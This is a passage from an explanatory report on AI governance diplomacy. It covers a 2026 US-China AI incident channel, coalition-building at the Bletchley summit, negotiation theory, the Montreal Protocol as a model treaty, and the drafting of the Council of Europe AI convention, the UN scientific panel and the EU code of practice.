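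Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September Trump had said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

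Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA found that none of the written statements released after the talks contained this. China's foreign ministry wrote only about human control in general.

If both presidents meant it, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is a much weaker commitment, because each government published the sentence in 2024, and this time an official with a complaint could cite only Bessent's recollection. The understanding also doesn't specify how much a human has to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch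 Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents, and that without defined limits, commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine.

The text may be missing for innocent reasons. Leaders sometimes agree on a principle and leave the wording to officials. China may have been unwilling to publish anything about its armed forces in a document prepared by trade officials. Bessent may also have mistaken a general remark by Xi for a specific promise.

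The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from earlier that month. It is unclear whether the round took place or settled any of the open questions about the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What AI gained and lost by joining the trade talks

By September 2026, Bessent and He had been meeting regularly for about a year and a half on subjects such as tariffs, rare earths and TikTok (TTNews, 2026). They had staff who knew each other, a schedule and access to both presidents. A separate AI negotiation would have had to set all of this up while the technology kept advancing. The 2024 Geneva talks, which the Chinese foreign ministry led, lacked these arrangements, and this may be one reason they ended after a single round.

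The trade talks also let negotiators combine AI with other issues, a practice called issue linkage. The September package included new boards for trade and investment and a plan to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A modest AI clause was easy to accept in a package of that size because neither leader had to defend it by itself.

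The arrangement has drawbacks. Treasury and commerce officials have no authority over the armed forces, which may be why the understanding on military AI reached the public through a television interview. The arrangement also brings AI safety closer to the dispute over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. The Treasury is therefore running the dialogue on AI risks while restricting China's AI industry. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the United States would use a report about a failed Chinese model to justify its next restriction.

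### How channels fail

A channel can fail because the people in it have no authority to commit their governments. The scientists who signed the Venice statement could not make any government register a model. Officials can have the same problem when their leader contradicts them. Trump's remarks in September gave Chinese officials reason to wonder whether Bessent's proposals would last. Trump's approval of the fact sheet resolved that doubt for the two items it contains, but not for the exchange on testing models that Bessent described in November.

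Other channels fade after the first meeting because nobody has the job of arranging the second. The Geneva talks ended that way. The 2026 dialogue has done better so far, since the governments set a date for another round. But on 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry would not say when it would be or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. This was probably routine, because the trade negotiators were preparing the meeting, but the foreign ministry, which would normally manage a diplomatic crisis, did not appear to be in charge of a channel intended for such crises.

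Governments also cut channels deliberately. Under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea, American and Chinese naval officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Both cases came at times of high tension, when an incident channel would matter most. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful at such times if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information. An engineer who reports a runaway agent to a counterpart makes a smaller political concession than a defence secretary who takes a call, so a channel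 between technical staff might be easier to keep open.

The American side of the dialogue depends heavily on Bessent. He leads on relations with China generally, he built the dialogue with He, and he is the main public source for what the two presidents agreed about military AI. If he left the government or lost Trump's confidence, his successor would inherit a fact sheet with two sentences on AI and no published procedure. The Cochran agreement depended less on any one person once there were instruments in the ground and people paid to run them. A staffed office on each side, with a written threshold and an occasional test message, would likewise make the handling of AI incidents less dependent on individuals.

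The trade truce that accompanies the AI dialogue runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the two governments let the truce lapse but still answer each other's messages about AI, the channel will no longer depend on the talks that created it.

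## Deciding whom to invite and in what order

The incident channel connects two governments that were already negotiating about trade. For a wider agreement, someone has to decide whom else to invite and in what order. Heads of government usually make the formal decision, but the officials who draw up the list and make the first calls can influence the result before drafting begins.

### Working backward from the hardest party

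James Sebenius, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, considers "start with your friends" an unreliable rule. Negotiators often follow it because they assume that early support helps to win over everyone else. *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, from the Program on Negotiation, gives the example of the coalition that the United States built after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel seemed to be the strongest American ally in the region, but its formal membership might have kept Arab states out. The US government left Israel out, relied on its tacit support and began negotiations elsewhere.

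Sebenius's alternative, backward mapping, starts from the agreement the organiser wants. The organiser lists everyone who is or might be involved, with their interests and what they would do without a deal, and estimates how hard each would be to win over and how much their agreement is worth. They also note who influences whom, who tends to defer to whom and who owes a favour. The organiser then picks the hardest party to persuade and asks whose prior agreement would make that party most likely to say yes. They repeat the question for the hardest of those parties, and keep working backward until they reach someone they can approach immediately.

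Suppose a British official in 2023 wanted one declaration that both the United States and China would sign. China is probably the hardest party to persuade. It is more likely to accept if the Americans attend and if enough developing countries attend that the meeting doesn't look like a Western club. The Americans are more likely to accept China's presence if they trust the host and can discuss sensitive matters without Chinese officials in the room. The official would therefore get American consent first, then approach large developing countries, and then China. Actual British officials may have reasoned differently.

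Theory also gives some support for starting with the most powerful party. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, by Reisinger and Münster, models an organiser who bargains with two parties in turn, where each deal also affects the other party. The total gain is highest when the organiser begins with the stronger bargainer. But when each deal benefits the other party, the organiser often prefers the less efficient order. AI safety probably fits that case, since tests that stop an American model from escaping also protect China. A summit host may therefore have selfish reasons to collect weaker parties' signatures first, although real summits involve many more parties than the model.

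Amodei's plan of September 2026 also had an order, with common limits among democracies first and talks with authoritarian governments later. In backward mapping, the test of this order is whether an agreement among democracies would make China more willing to join. It might, if Chinese leaders thought they could not keep pace and would gain from limits on everyone. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2023 that export controls could have this effect (Henshall 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). But Beijing could also see a democratic bloc as one more attempt to hold China back. In practice, the United States and China agreed on their incident channel before the democracies agreed on any common limits.

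### A small strict group or a large loose one

The organiser also has to choose how many parties to invite. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued for starting small. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries that share a body of water, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would tolerate the most. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the sixth country's preference wins, because a majority prefers it to anything stricter or looser. If only the five strictest join, the third country's preference wins, and the limit is much tighter. The group can admit the other six later, when they are ready to accept that limit, but until then those six accept no limit.

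Gilligan objects that this result depends on every member having to follow the same rule. If members can have different obligations, as they do under the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, a reluctant country can join with a modest promise that doesn't loosen anyone else's. The other members then get something in return for their own restraint, so a larger group may even agree to do more. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also consider the supposed trade-off too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others.

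Whether a small group suits an AI agreement probably depends on what members must do. Governments could promise to test different numbers of models without weakening one another's promises. Limits on training are harder to vary, because a developer might move its work to the member with the loosest limit. For those limits, a small group with a common rule is more attractive, provided it includes the countries where developers could go.

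It also matters whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. A group can share its test methods and incident warnings only with members to give outsiders a reason to join. But slower AI development would make everyone safer, including a country that refused to slow down, so the countries whose restraint matters most may be tempted to stay out.

### How one hesitant party can stop the rest

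Few governments want to be the first to sign a burdensome agreement, and some will wait until most of the others have signed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter presented a simple model of this kind of behaviour in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision in which the costs or benefits depend on how many others make the same choice.

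Suppose six parties will sign an agreement once 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others have signed, respectively. The first signs without waiting for anyone, which leads the second to sign, then the third, and so on until all six have signed. If the second party instead needs two others, the first still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the agreement ends with one signatory.

If a broker reassures that one party enough to lower its threshold from two to one, the number of signatories rises from one to six. The same effort may achieve nothing when the thresholds are far apart, as in the last row of this table.

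| Thresholds of the six parties | How many sign | How many sign if a broker lowers the second party's threshold by one |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1 |

In general, everyone joins only if, at each stage, more parties are ready to sign than have signed already (Macy and Evtushenko 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). In the second row, after one signature, the only party ready is the one that has already signed.

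A broker can also get past a gap by arranging for parties to sign together. In the second row, two parties each need two others to sign. If they sign at the same moment, each has the other and the first signatory, and the remaining three follow in turn. In the third row, all six would have to sign together, and a single refusal would prevent that. A summit makes joint signing easier because governments can give conditional answers in private and announce them on the same day.

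Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. An observer who saw one signature in the second row might conclude that the other five people opposed the agreement, although four of them have the same thresholds as in the first row. In his own example of 100 people, raising one person's threshold from one to two reduced a riot of 100 to one person breaking a window.

Real groups may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko found that the result depends less on a single gap if people sometimes act a little before or after their threshold. This effect is much stronger in larger groups, so an organiser with six governments can't rely on it. In Majumdar and Mukand's model of mass movements (*The Leader as Catalyst*, 2010), small differences in a leader's ability can have large effects near a threshold, but even a very able leader fails when people think change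 is unlikely.

The model has two other weaknesses when applied to governments. Governments care who has signed as well as how many, so a small country might follow the United States but ignore ten others. They also have reason to hide their thresholds, since a government that seems reluctant may win concessions. Company heads' thresholds are just as hard to infer. Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, hours after Amodei's, suggested a threshold of one, but he might have made it even if Amodei had not made his.

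### How Britain gathered the parties at Bletchley

During a visit to Washington in June 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Britain had some claim to the role, because Google DeepMind began there and the government had put an initial £100 million into its taskforce on advanced AI. An American host would probably have had more trouble attracting China.

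By late August Sunak had appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives. According to the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, they had about three months to bring together the leading AI nations and experts. Clifford's contacts were mainly in companies and Black's in governments. Global Government Forum's *UK to host global AI safety summit* notes that Black had negotiated for Britain at the G7 and G20 and had been a deputy national security adviser.

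Their talks with governments and companies began in the first week of September. The same week, the UK government published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working together, safety measures for companies, joint research, and examples of AI used for good. Discussion of risks would focus on the most powerful systems, including the danger that they might spread knowledge useful for biological weapons. British officials limited what others could ask for by publishing the agenda so early. The narrow agenda also made a quick agreement more likely, since governments that disagree about privacy or jobs can still agree that AI shouldn't help people make such weapons.

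The organisers also kept expectations modest. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented the meeting as only the beginning of a global process. Even so, Gill recalls in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that some key delegates did not confirm until shortly before the event.

### The argument over China

In August the government seems to have planned a meeting of friendly countries. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported that "like-minded" nations would attend. Either the government had not yet decided to invite China or it was not ready to announce the decision.

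The invitation was awkward for Britain, which had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and officially described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider, arguing that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he presumes that Sunak got American consent before inviting China, which would fit the order that backward mapping suggests.

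Although the United States had agreed that China could be invited, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, two weeks before the summit. The next day Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he opposed such barriers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) observed at the end of the month that Beijing had accepted the invitation but seemed to be keeping the option of withdrawing at the last minute. Several G7 leaders had decided not to come, so China's attendance had become more important to the summit's standing.

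China did attend, and on 1 November its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip controls. Drexel thought it would be a mistake to see the summit as a sign of cooperation when the United States had declared something close to economic war on China. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, was more hopeful. He told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were not on good terms.

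Sunak's decision to invite China looks right if the aim was for the US and China to accept the same description of the problem. As Martin points out, excluding China would not have slowed its AI development. It would also have removed the main reason for a new kind of meeting, because the G7 could already bring the allies together. The invitation had much less effect on relations between the US and China, whose Geneva talks six months later ended after one round.

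### Two days and two groups

Just over a hundred people took part on the first day, including ministers, company executives, scientists and a few campaigners. That day, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration (Henshall counts 29 countries, presumably including the EU). Because the governments published it at the start, they must have agreed on the wording beforehand, and nobody could reopen it over a dispute at the meeting.

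In the declaration, the governments recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, though these might differ between countries. They also agreed to meet again in 2024. The signatories included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Israel. This range of countries is impressive, but few governments could have objected to the terms.

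The second day was smaller. According to *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), those who joined Sunak in the final closed session included then US vice-president Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, and the heads of AI companies. They discussed harder questions, such as how to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous and how to check that countries keep their commitments.

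Some of the governments also agreed with companies on testing new models before release. Cuéllar, who was in the session, writes that all 28 governments joined, while Martin writes that only a Western subset did. Martin is closer, since the published statement lists ten countries and the EU. These include Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China, India or Brazil.

The two-day format let Sunak avoid choosing between a loose agreement among many countries and a strict one among a few. China could sign the general text, and the Americans could discuss tests of their models without Chinese officials present. The split worked because the two agreements did not depend on each other. A limit on how fast companies train new models would be harder to divide this way, since American companies would want to know what their Chinese rivals had accepted.

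### What the invitations cost

Martin considered both the declaration and the testing agreement rather thin on detail. A text for 28 governments can include only what the most reluctant of them will accept, and the delegates disagreed on important points. According to Cuéllar, most of them saw serious risks in fully open release of powerful models, but a few rejected any restriction. Some wanted to concentrate on catastrophic dangers, and others on bias, disinformation and jobs. The testing agreement, which came from a smaller and friendlier group, was more specific than the declaration but still voluntary. The number of governments therefore explains part of the weakness, but even close allies were not ready for binding rules in 2023.

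Choosing guests also offends those left out. The 28 signatories made up about a seventh of the UN's members, and only three of them (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were African. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most. Martin expected even Nigeria, Brazil and India, which had signed, to want more say in future because the discussion risked looking Anglo-American. Governments that aren't invited can take the subject to a body where they have a vote, such as the UN General Assembly.

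A host also wants credit, which affects what it asks for. Gill thought Sunak had reason to be pleased, but suspected that he was also thinking of his legacy, and that other countries had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as they had embraced it. The Americans made their own announcements that week, including an executive order and a safety institute, and some newspapers wrote that they had upstaged their host. Martin thought the summit might instead have pushed Washington to act sooner, which would be an achievement Britain could not easily claim credit for.

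Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also claimed some credit for its staff, writing that they had helped to sketch out the safety institute, argued for testing before release and made an early case for an international panel of experts. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in promoting his own organization's role.

Rivalry over credit can be useful because it gives a government a reason to spend money and political effort on a meeting that benefits everyone. South Korea and France quickly agreed to host the next two summits. But a long list of signatories makes a better announcement than a demanding text with five signatories, so a host may accept a weaker text to get more of them. An official who wants the stricter text can try to give the host both the long list and a stricter agreement, as Black and Clifford did by adding a smaller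 group on the second day.

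## Drafting and bargaining over the text

British officials had the Bletchley Declaration ready before most of the guests arrived. This is possible when a text is short and general. Governments that want a binding or detailed text usually negotiate it clause by clause, for months or years, and choose someone to chair the talks. The chair often comes from a country with little power over AI, but can have more influence on the wording than most ministers.

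### What a chair controls

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments that guard their authority carefully still let one person run the procedure because talks among many parties tend to fail without a chair. The agenda fills with more subjects than the delegates can handle. Governments also hide what they would accept, so talks can collapse even when a deal would suit everyone.

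The chair controls the agenda, deciding how often the parties meet, whether they meet in full session or in a small group, which subjects come first and who speaks. The chair also sums up what the parties agreed in each session, and a delegate who remembers it differently has to object in front of everyone.

The chair also has private knowledge, because parties describe their real limits to the chair in separate meetings. With this knowledge, the chair can find a deal that no single party could identify. The parties would be unwise to tell each other their limits, because a government that reveals the least it would accept will probably get exactly that, and can no longer trade its concessions for something else.

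The parties often let the chair write a single draft that everyone amends, instead of working from competing proposals. Delegates then spend their time on the chair's sentences. Wording that nobody objects to stays in, and a government that dislikes a clause has to use up goodwill to remove it.

Tallberg expects chairs to use these powers for themselves as well as for the group. If several texts would satisfy everyone, a chair can steer the parties towards the one closest to the chair's own preference. This is harder when every party has a veto, because fewer texts are acceptable and any of them is hard to find. Governments also guard against a chair's bias through their choice of chair. They may rotate the job, elect someone whose country has moderate or weak views on the subject, appoint co-chairs who can monitor each other, or choose an international official, who is usually biased towards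 more cooperation.

Other political scientists think chairs are less calculating than this and mostly try to be impartial because everyone expects it of them. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators* (Walker and Biedenkopf 2020) compares the failed 2009 Copenhagen climate talks with the successful 2015 Paris talks. It finds that parties let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate only when they believe the chair is competent and acting in good faith. This is compatible with Tallberg's account, since parties confide only in chairs they trust. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs at the UN, add that a chair's influence depends on which powerful governments support the chair's initiatives.

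### The Montreal Protocol

In the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a mediator and a powerful state's negotiator worked on the same text. The talks covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

In 1985, governments signed a first ozone treaty in Vienna that promised research but required no cuts. At the last moment of that conference, the United States and its allies proposed a separate resolution authorising the UN's environment agency, UNEP, to reopen talks and aim for a binding protocol by 1987. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the American negotiator's history of the talks, credits the resolution's adoption partly to Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and partly to pressure from UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba.

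Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, formally chaired the talks that followed, but Tolba, an Egyptian botanist, ran the agency that organised them. At the Geneva session in April 1987, Tolba acted as a chair would, meeting the heads of the main delegations privately and producing an unofficial draft with staged cuts.

Richard Benedick was the chief negotiator for the United States, one of the largest producers and users of CFCs. An American colleague recalled in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of US diplomacy, that there were in effect two American delegations in Montreal. Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over the target year and the percentage cut, while the colleague handled the articles on control measures, trade with countries outside the agreement, and developing countries.

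The main opponent was the 12-member European Community. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that company executives often served on official delegations. His team came across a Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. The Americans wanted to phase out nearly all production, while the Europeans preferred a cap. They settled on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

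The Montreal Protocol's drafters won over reluctant governments by giving them different terms. The Soviet Union could count factories that were already in its five-year plan, the European Community could meet its consumption limit jointly, and developing countries got a ten-year grace period. The protocol also made staying out expensive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012) says this rule undoubtedly helped the ozone agreements become the first to include every country. By July 2026 the protocol had 198 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

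Another clause lets the parties tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without sending the change back to every parliament. They have used it far more than most of the drafters probably expected. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification, but the protocol has grown from eight chemicals in 1987 to nearly 100 now. An AI treaty would need a similar clause, because thresholds for training computation go out of date. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

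### When a treaty takes effect

The drafters also had to decide how many governments must ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. If the number is too low, the treaty restricts the first governments to join while large competitors stay out, but if it is too high, a few governments can block the treaty by not ratifying it.

UNEP's *Article 16* requires at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. The Americans had at first wanted 90 per cent, which would have let any group of countries with more than a tenth of consumption block the protocol. The two-thirds threshold raised the share needed to block it to more than a third.

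The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect once enough countries ratify it, so a handful of small European countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. This does little harm in a human rights convention, since each country mostly changes its own conduct. A treaty limiting the training of powerful models would probably need a condition like the Montreal Protocol's, such as ratification by countries holding two-thirds of the world's advanced AI chips. The United States could then block the treaty alone, but a training limit without the United States would achieve little.

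### Who made the Montreal Protocol?

Participants disagree about who deserves the credit for the Montreal Protocol. In *Dr. Mostafa Tolba, Father of Montreal Protocol, Dies at 93*, Durwood Zaelke of the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an environmental group, says Tolba was responsible "more than anyone". A colleague adds that Tolba liked to call the protocol a "start and strengthen" treaty, in which the parties began modestly, learned that they could replace the chemicals and then did more. In his 13-page Senate testimony, Benedick credits scientists above all, also describes the decisions of American industry and President Reagan, and does not mention Tolba.

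The Los Angeles Times (1992) described Tolba as a man whom environmentalists saw as a hero and many others viewed with suspicion. Fiona McConnell, Britain's chief negotiator in the later biodiversity talks, wrote of his "bullying, cajoling, wheedling and threatening tactics" (quoted in Dodds, 2016, *Dr. Mostafa Kamal Tolba UNEP’s second Executive Director dies*). She also noticed that he was always courteous to the Americans, so as not to give them an excuse. In the biodiversity talks, too, an informal text by Tolba and the chair, a Chilean ambassador, prepared the ground for the final version.

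Industry had made a deal easier before the formal talks began. In September 1986 an American alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international limits. So did DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Without this change, Benedick would have had a much weaker position to defend, and Tolba's draft might have had no American support. Tolba probably contributed the deadline and a draft that both sides could accept. Someone else might have found similar terms, but perhaps not by 1987.

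### Bargaining at home

Late in the talks, officials in Washington who opposed regulation tried to reverse the American position and nearly had Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The press and Congress ridiculed them, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this kind of situation a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments and also with groups at home, which may include a parliament, ministries, companies and voters. The negotiator's win-set is the range of terms that the groups at home would accept and carry out. A deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap. Approval at home need not involve a formal vote, because the consent of a ministry or an industry also matters if it can prevent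 the government from carrying out a deal.

Suppose three parties are negotiating safety tests for AI models, and we can rate any text for strictness from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (a complete ban). Party A would accept anything from 0 to 4, B anything from 3 to 8, and C anything from 2 to 6. All three would accept a text between 3 and 4. If an election in A's country narrows A's range to 0 to 2, no chair can find a text that all three will sign, because B accepts nothing below 3.

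| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | C accepts | Texts that all members accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0–4 | 3–8 | 2–6 | 3–4 |
| A's range shrinks | 0–2 | 3–8 | 2–6 | None |
| A gets something that makes 3 acceptable | 0–3 | 3–8 | 2–6 | 3 only |
| B and C go ahead without A | Not a member | 3–8 | 2–6 | 3–6 |

A narrow range is also a bargaining advantage. If A persuades the others at the start that it can't go above 3, the only possible text is 3, the mildest in the original overlap. Putnam describes American negotiators using this tactic over the Panama Canal, when they reminded Panama that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. But if A claims that its limit is 2, the talks fail even though a deal was possible. A chair who knows A's real limit can prevent this.

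Negotiators may also promise more than their own side will approve, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. After one round of trade talks, for example, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up. Because of this risk, other governments ask for more in return.

Divisions at home can make an international deal easier to reach. Suppose 45 per cent of a parliament's members want text X or nothing, another 45 per cent want text Y or nothing, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. Either text could then pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator has two texts to offer. If 90 per cent instead wanted X or nothing, only X could pass.

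### Widening a range

A negotiator can widen a win-set with a side payment, something of value unrelated to the text. The Carter administration offered public works projects to win over wavering senators during the Panama Canal debate. Putnam argues that a negotiator should judge a side payment by how many undecided people it persuades rather than by its total value, so a small favour to the right senator can be more useful than a large benefit to the whole country.

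Early in the ozone talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The 1987 protocol promised developing countries help only in general terms. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for those countries to switch to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Issue linkage can also widen the range of possible agreements, because a party may give way on one subject to gain on another. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to extra public spending or tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Neither leader could easily have made these concessions alone. But some officials in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the package gave them enough support to win. Helmut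 Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately favoured the spending but pretended in public to be reluctant and let the others push him into it.

An official who wants another country to accept a clause on AI should therefore look for a ministry there that already wants it. Bessent's package with China, for example, probably depended on Chinese officials who were themselves worried about AI incidents.

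Linkage can also make a negotiation unmanageable. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each agency sets the position on its own subject, other governments will almost certainly reject the whole package. They could reject a country's AI position for the same reason if its intelligence agencies wrote the clause on inspections and its trade ministry wrote the one on chips.

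### Companies in the Council of Europe's convention

From 2022 to 2024, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Switzerland belongs to the Council but not to the EU, and has no frontier AI company. Tallberg would expect governments to elect someone from such a country because it has less reason to favour the US or the EU.

The hardest question was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to bind public authorities and let each country decide whether to extend the obligations to companies. Regulating companies directly would probably have required new American law, which Congress was not passing. The EU was about to adopt its AI Act, which covers companies, and did not want a weaker international standard. The United States was not a member and had no vote in the committee, but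 the other governments wanted its signature.

In early 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a group that only governments could attend, reportedly at American request. Campaign groups that had followed the earlier talks objected. Putnam's reasoning suggests that closed talks help negotiators, because publicity draws in people who don't mind if the talks fail, which narrows what a government can accept. But the excluded groups were also the most likely to insist that the text cover companies.

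In December 2023 the draft still contained alternative versions of the clause on scope. The final version, which the committee agreed in March 2024, applies the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but may choose its own measures. Activities that protect national security are exempt, and national defence is outside the convention altogether.

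The clause widened the range of terms all the governments could accept by letting each choose its own obligations, as the Montreal Protocol did. But the Montreal Protocol gave every country a numerical target that others could check, while this clause lets a government choose measures that nobody has defined. Still, it got the United States, Britain and the EU to sign on the first day, 5 September 2024. The United States would probably have rejected a clause that bound all companies equally, and the EU would have found it hard to accept one that left companies out. The drafting group met in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording came from Schneider, his secretariat or one of the delegations.

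### Two ambassadors and the UN's scientific panel

When the UN General Assembly negotiates a resolution, its president often asks two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, to run the talks and write the drafts. For the resolution that created the scientific panel on AI, they were Maritza Chan of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez of Spain. Choosing one from a developing country and one from a developed country reassures both groups, and each co-facilitator can check the other's influence.

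Governments had agreed in principle to the panel in September 2024, in the UN's Global Digital Compact. Renata Dwan, who worked on those talks, told Goldberg that several governments had resisted language on AI safety. Some developing countries suspected that "safety" would be a way to deny them the technology, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had done.

The co-facilitators circulated successive drafts from March to August 2025. Under their final text, the panel would study AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The same resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every government has a seat. A government that cared little for the panel could support the resolution for the sake of the dialogue, and vice versa.

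The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The co-facilitators achieved this partly by postponing the most divisive decision, who would sit on the panel. When the General Assembly voted on the members six months later, the United States opposed them. Postponing the decision was probably right, because by then the panel existed in law and the United States could not stop it with one vote.

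### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to being an international agreement, although it is based on an EU law, the AI Act. The Act lists developers' duties in broad terms, and the code explains how to meet them. Companies from Europe and the United States choose whether to sign it.

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the groups drafting the code. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures against serious risks, and Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

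The chairs had more control over the text than Schneider did, because the participants could comment but had no veto. The companies had power because they could refuse to sign. The March draft shortened the list of dangers that developers of the most capable models had to assess, making others, such as threats to fundamental rights, optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The final code requires those developers to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

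By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

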